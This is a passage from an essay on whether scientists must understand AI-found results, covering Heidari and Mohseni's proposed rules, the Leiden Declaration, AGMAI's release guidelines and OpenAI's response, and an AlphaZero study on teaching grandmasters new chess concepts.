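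Heidari and Mohseni reply that AI differs from earlier tools in two ways. First, AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding it required, whereas opticians still knew how to grind lenses after astronomers stopped doing it. Second, AI can carry out the whole process, including the criticism that might expose its errors, while earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results. They give the example of the four-colour theorem, whose proof mathematicians came to accept partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. A proof by AI may come with no strategy that anyone understands.

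The replies identify a real difference, but it need not be permanent. Nobody understood the Unique Games proof when OpenAI released it, but Moshkovitz and her colleagues found its main idea after several weeks. Whether a society permanently loses understanding depends on whether it continues to train and pay people who can work out the ideas in such proofs.

A requirement that humans understand their tools may be impossible to enforce on everyone. *Scientific slop* argues that restraint on a technology works only if there are substitutes, if people gain little by breaking the rules, or if regulators can control one crucial point in its supply. AI meets none of these conditions. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on strict containment for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, but they relaxed the rules within a decade as competition grew. The objection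 is much weaker against paying for explanations, since one country can do that whatever its competitors do.

### AI as a member of the community that understands

If an AI system could explain a result, criticise it and apply it to new cases, one might count the system as a member of the scientific community and say that the community already understands the result. A reader of Georgescu's essay raised a similar point. Georgescu had argued, following de Regt, that a theory becomes intelligible only when scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully, and the reader asked what human scientists have that another layer of AI tools, built to apply discoveries, would lack.

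Heidari and Mohseni accept that AI systems could become members of scientific communities. Communities decide who belongs and who can be held responsible, and they have revised both decisions before. At present, AI systems can't answer for their claims as scientists do. But Heidari and Mohseni say that even if AI systems became full members, humans would still need to understand the world, because science serves human ends and can do so only if humans hold the understanding. If a system understood the world and no human did, people would be left with only control.

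Defining the aim of science as human understanding and then concluding that AI's understanding doesn't count towards it looks circular. The argument from self-government gives a better reason to require human understanding, because humans live with the decisions and so need to be able to contest them.

But most villagers in the flood example could not follow the hydrology either, and would rely on an expert who was on their side. If an AI system could do that job honestly, answer their questions and find the error in the bridge height, they would be about as well placed as with a human engineer, though they would need some assurance that it was independent of the city's model and that someone would answer for its mistakes. An AI system that could explain its findings this well could probably also teach them to a human engineer, and then the disagreement about membership would matter much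 less. The difficult case is a result that AI systems understand but people cannot learn, which Heidari and Mohseni would not count as understood.

### Understanding as an achievement

The last argument makes no claim about what understanding is useful for:

1. Understanding something is an achievement, since a person has to grasp it herself.
2. Such achievements are valuable in themselves.
3. An oracle that only gives answers does not provide understanding.
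4. So if people stopped trying to understand the world, they would lose something valuable even if every answer they received was correct and safe to use.

Shah makes a related argument that distinguishes doing science from producing it. A student who completes a PhD writes a dissertation but also learns to think differently, which he considers part of what makes science valuable. If an AI system wrote the same dissertation, no student would have learned to think differently by writing it.

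A critic can accept all of this and still deny that taxpayers should pay for it. People climb mountains and play chess because they value the achievement, and they kept playing chess after engines overtook them. But few would delay a cure so that a person could have the satisfaction of finding it. Heidari and Mohseni say that intrinsic value helps to justify the cost, but they don't say how to weigh it against lives.

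Governments fund things that people value for their own sake, such as museums, orchestras and telescopes. Most of what astronomers learn about the early universe will never cure anyone, and there would be little point in funding the work if it didn't bring understanding. The intrinsic value of understanding can therefore justify paying mathematicians to study a proof that Lean has already checked, but it can't justify keeping a tested drug from patients until scientists understand how it works, because the delay would harm patients for the sake of an achievement that belongs mostly to others.

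This argument has one advantage over the arguments from control and error correction. Those would lose force if people found dependable ways to confirm what AI systems do and what goals they have, but Heidari and Mohseni point out that intrinsic value and self-government would matter just as much as before.

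## Rules for using results before they are understood

The value of understanding can't justify keeping a tested drug from patients, but people who use the drug before anyone understands how it works may still owe something in return. Some would say they owe nothing if the tests were good enough, while others would have them wait for the explanation. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed intermediate rules that let people use a checked result at once if they mark it as unexplained, credit those who explain it, or make whoever released it pay for the explanation.

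### A two-part test for handing work to AI

Heidari and Mohseni have worked out the most detailed set of rules. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their rules won't expire with the next model. Before researchers hand a task to AI, they should ask two questions:

- Human understanding: can the scientific community still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and will it keep the skills to do so?
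- Human direction: do accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends?

The second question is about what the first section called subordination of judgement. Heidari and Mohseni divide this judgement between two groups. Public institutions and the communities affected by research set its goals and priorities and decide how to use it, while researchers choose hypotheses, methods and interpretations. Sometimes the two groups have to decide together, for instance on how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences.

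Whether a task passes the test can depend on the field. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, researchers gain understanding mainly by combining the studies, so they can leave the searching to AI. An ethnographer learns about people through her relationships with them, so an AI system in her place would be doing different research.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that an AI system should not replace people in choosing research questions, even if it knew their values perfectly and might choose better. They compare the choice to an election. Even if AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They admit that funders and scientists now choose most questions with little input from the people affected.

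Nobody can see whether a researcher formed her own interpretation before she asked an AI system for one, so the two prefer rules that others can check. A named person would answer for each research question and conclusion, and examiners and reviewers would check whether authors can defend their work without AI. Papers would list the references their authors have read and understood separately from those they have only consulted.

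### Four rules and an exception

The test helps researchers to understand their own work, but it can't stop AI from producing verified results faster than people can absorb them. For results that scientists have verified but nobody understands, Heidari and Mohseni propose four more rules:

- Labelling: a paper that reports an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Dependence: authors whose argument relies on a result that nobody understands say so.
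- Building understanding: explaining a verified result counts as research in its own right, so funders pay for it and institutions give credit for it.
- Priority: researchers first explain results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect human direction.

The package insert for paracetamol already applies something like the first rule. But a yes-or-no label can't show that pharmacologists partly understand how the drug works. A useful label would have to identify the missing part of the explanation.

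People who use a labelled result early need no special permission under these rules. The urgent-need exception is for cases in which the research itself should skip the work of understanding. Suppose that a new virus is spreading, and that an AI system could find a treatment and interpret the data months sooner if nobody stopped to follow its reasoning. Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers suspend or postpone the human-understanding part of the test on four conditions:

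1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the suspension through a democratic process.
3. Researchers disclose it.
4. The results get priority for later understanding.

Human direction stays in force throughout, so people would still decide who gets the treatment first.

The second condition is difficult to meet in an emergency, because a parliament might spend more time debating the suspension than the researchers would save by it. The parliament would probably have to define in advance which emergencies qualify. Heidari and Mohseni reply to such doubts that people will set understanding aside for speed anyway, and that an explicit procedure at least lets others review the decision.

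### The Leiden Declaration and the advisory group

Mathematicians have drawn up their own rules. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), a working group of 16 people, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The working group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to look actively for the sources behind an AI system's ideas, and to keep sole responsibility for the correctness of their papers. It suggests that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools find. It also asks mathematicians choosing a tool to consider whether preserving the field's values may be worth a delay in results, but it doesn't forbid anyone to use an unexplained theorem.

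The declaration reflects the technology of May 2026, and its drafters were mostly thinking of human authors who had used AI. By the autumn, AI companies had proofs that no human author could take responsibility for. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to create an independent group instead. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group's nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

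AGMAI asked the mathematical community for advice, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports the group's concern that the practice could create a two-tier system, in which the companies advance faster than everyone else.

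The rest of the advice is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, she should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. For papers that nobody understands yet, AGMAI asks the company to:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently
- have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction
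- deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proofs as far as possible
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- help to pay for the work of understanding, while existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money

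The first request responds to a real failing. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The last request would make the companies pay for the backlog they create, whereas Heidari and Mohseni look mainly to research funders.

In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) had already argued that mathematicians should adopt a standard from experimental science and demand a detailed account of how AI agents reached a result. A reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians how an idea came to them. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to learn how to use the new tools and be able to settle disputes over who was first, and that repeating the process was not his main concern. Both are good reasons to publish the prompts, but the prompts don't explain why the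 theorem is true.

### Whether OpenAI followed the recommendations

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after the group's advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company said it had followed the guidelines, and it did follow some of them. It reported how many problems it had tried and estimated that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that it published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten problems and promised to fund a series of conferences. It put the papers in its own repository but said it was looking for a community-hosted one. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that the repository keeps a history of corrections and withdrawals.

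OpenAI did not give computing times for individual problems or say which ones the model had failed to solve. It did not name the model either, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Both that article and Engadget report that OpenAI withheld the prompts, but thezvi quotes from the main prompt, so at least part of it became public.

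Engadget also wrote that the advisory group had confirmed the results. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, however, the group stated that taking part did not amount to validating them, and that publication was only the first step towards human understanding.

Every result in the release came from an unreleased model, so OpenAI had not met the group's opening request. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, made this its main complaint in a statement the day after the release. It accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the group's position while claiming legitimacy from it (AHM, 2026). The accusation is fair about the opening request, but the group had written its other recommendations for companies that would not grant that request.

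AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but later in October OpenAI at first withheld its Yang-Mills manuscript. At the Royal Society meeting on 29 October, mathematicians complained that the companies were not keeping their promises to be more transparent, according to Hindustan Times.

### Credit for explaining a proof

Even a company that followed every recommendation would leave most of the explaining to mathematicians, who have traditionally earned more credit for proving a theorem first than for explaining someone else's proof. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss this and related problems. Their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) recommends that the profession stop placing primary value on proving a result first, especially when anyone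 could easily get the argument from an AI tool. It also recommends that departments treat turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution, and that they credit a mathematician's own proof or partial progress when AI has covered the same ground.

Under one of their proposals, a paper that uses a theorem would cite whichever account of it helps the reader most, so citations that now go to the first proof could go to a good explanation instead. Authors who don't clearly divide their roles would have to understand the paper in detail as a group and take responsibility for its claims. Harvard CMSA says that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility.

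At a Stanford University symposium, Terence Tao described "proof digestion" as streamlining a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it with earlier work and future directions. According to The Stanford Daily, he said the right measure of success is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions".

The questions are the important part of this test, because a speaker could recite a summary an AI system wrote for her but would struggle when someone asked why a simpler argument fails. The test is easier to apply than a general demand for understanding, because a department can organise a seminar. Moshkovitz's lecture on the Unique Games proof comes close to meeting the test. For a very long proof, several speakers might each have to explain a part.

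### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A mathematician trying to understand a proof can start from a written argument, but a neural network's knowledge may exist only in its weights. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to transfer some of this knowledge to people from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

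When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network turns the position into a long list of numbers, z. The program also looks ahead, and prefers some sequences of moves to others. The researchers compared the positions along a preferred sequence (z⁺) with those along a worse one (z⁻). They looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. If one v satisfies this for many pairs, it may represent something AlphaZero aims for in such positions. The researchers treated each v as a possible concept, although it had no name.

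They then filtered the candidate concepts for whether they could be taught and whether they were new. They tested the first by taking an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know a concept, training it on a few positions where the concept was important, and testing it on others. They kept the concept if the earlier version learned to choose the same moves as AlphaZero. They tested whether a concept was new by checking if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's own games than from games between people.

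Four top grandmasters took part in the final stage. They solved a set of positions on their own, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The grandmasters saw moves without verbal explanations, so they may have learned to recognise a pattern without being able to say why it works. They could apply what they had learned to new positions, which is one part of understanding, but the experiment did not test the other parts in the same way. The researchers had also discarded concepts that they could not teach to another network, so the study doesn't show how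 much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

Scientists who tried this with a model of proteins or the weather would also be unable to ask a far stronger player for the right answer, and they would need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies usually keep secret.

### A drug, a theorem and a forecast

The main alternative to all these rules is to rely on tested reliability alone. People may then use a result if tests on similar cases show that it is unlikely enough to be wrong, given how serious an error would be, and they don't have to explain it afterwards. The table compares this rule with those of Heidari and Mohseni in three cases. Their paper discusses treatments and theorems but not the forecast, so the verdict on the forecast is inferred from their rules.

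| Case | Tested reliability alone | Heidari and Mohseni's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that passes trials | Prescribe it and watch for side effects | Prescribe it, label it as unexplained and pay for research on its mechanism |
| A certified theorem that others build on | Use it like any other theorem | Use it, declare it in papers that rely on it and explain it early |
| A forecast from a learned weather model | Use it if the model did well in similar weather | Use it if forecasters know enough about the model to judge whether it fits; people decide how to respond |

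Patients would get the drug on the same day under either rule. The rules differ over what happens next. Suppose that a trial included 5,000 patients and that the drug causes a fatal reaction in one person in 20,000. The probability that nobody in the trial has the reaction is

(1 − 1/20,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

If a million people then take the drug, about 50 will have it. Doctors who monitor their patients, as the rule of tested reliability can require, will eventually notice. A pharmacologist who knows how the drug works might identify the people at risk before they take it. The extra research is more worthwhile for a drug that millions of people take than for one that a few hundred patients need.

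The rules differ most on the theorem, though it is the least likely of the three results to be wrong. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, someone who cares only about reliability has no reason to treat the theorem differently from one that every student can prove. Heidari and Mohseni would still want it labeled, because mathematicians who can't explain a theorem also can't adapt its method to a new problem. If forty papers relied on it, each would have to say so, and the theorem would move up the list of results to explain. A journal that followed the Leiden Declaration's suggestion might go further and refuse to publish the proof without a human description of its main argument.

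The two rules give nearly the same answer about the forecast, even when an unusual hurricane is approaching. A supporter of tested reliability would still need an expert to judge whether the model's record applies to such a storm, and Heidari and Mohseni ask for much the same judgment before researchers adopt a method.

It makes more sense to label the weather model than each day's forecast, because explaining a forecast after the weather has passed would be of little use. The requirement to retain skills has a larger practical effect, because weather services would have to keep people who can work without the learned model. Human direction is also needed because an accountable official has to decide whether a 20 per cent chance of a hurricane is enough to evacuate a town, which can't be determined from a reliability score.

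### What the rules cost and who would enforce them

The next table lists the main drawback of each rule and the people best placed to enforce it. Some of the drawbacks and enforcers are inferences from how the rules would work.

| Rule | Main cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | People do work that AI could do faster, especially during training | Examiners, supervisors and reviewers |
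| Human direction | People may choose more slowly or with more bias than AI | Funders and public bodies |
| Labelling | Reviewers must test whether authors understand what they claim to | Journals; for drugs, regulators |
| Dependence | Authors must find out which results they rely on are unexplained | Journals |
| Building understanding | Specialists spend time on results that already work | Funders and universities |
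| Priority | Some results stay unexplained, and people argue over the order | Funders |
| Urgent-need exception | Researchers wait for a public decision | Governments |

Building understanding is probably the most expensive. Moshkovitz and her colleagues worked for about a month to explain the main idea of one proof. Suppose that each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release took three specialists a month:

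372 × 3 = 1,116 months, or 93 years of one person's work

At three hours each, the model's successful attempts took about 1,116 hours. A specialist works about 160 hours a month, so on these assumptions explaining the results would take people about 160 times as many hours as the model spent finding them. The priority rule matters because some of the results won't be worth a month of anyone's time.

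To enforce the rules, Heidari and Mohseni want funders to ask every applicant for a plan that says where the team will use AI and how its members will retain understanding. Journals would require a statement of what AI did and what people did in each phase of the work. Software can check that the statement is complete, but reviewers have to judge whether it is true. Since reviewers are scarce, journals would also have to limit how many papers each author may submit.

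These measures can influence academics, who need grants, jobs and publications, but an AI company can pay its own researchers and post its results online without going through a journal. Alper and colleagues note that mathematicians have a recognised role in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. They add that a company may be satisfied with results that nobody understands, because it can use formal mathematics to train its models. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, which gives the company an almost unlimited source of feedback without the need for explanations written for people.

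Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who joined the advisory group, acknowledges in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that companies can ignore the group's advice and that it would be naive to think they won't use it for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies released results if they refused to say how to do better. A reader of Woit's proposal was more pessimistic and thought that even a boycott by every academic in the world would make little difference to the companies' income. But OpenAI adopted part of the group's advice within a week, presumably because it cares what mathematicians think of its results.

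Drug companies have less freedom than AI companies, because a regulator must approve a new drug before they can sell it, and can require trials and decide what the label says. No regulator has to approve a new theorem before an AI company publishes it. Academics can still apply two of the rules without the company's help. They can label its theorems as unexplained, and journals can reject papers that don't disclose that they rely on those theorems.

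Mathematicians can't get the prompts, the list of failed problems or access to the model this way. They need the company's consent, a law, or their own models. Alper and colleagues call for regulation of the industry and for public computing facilities, and Heidari and Mohseni want publicly governed or open models for science. Researchers could look inside such a model, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, but they would still need money to run it.
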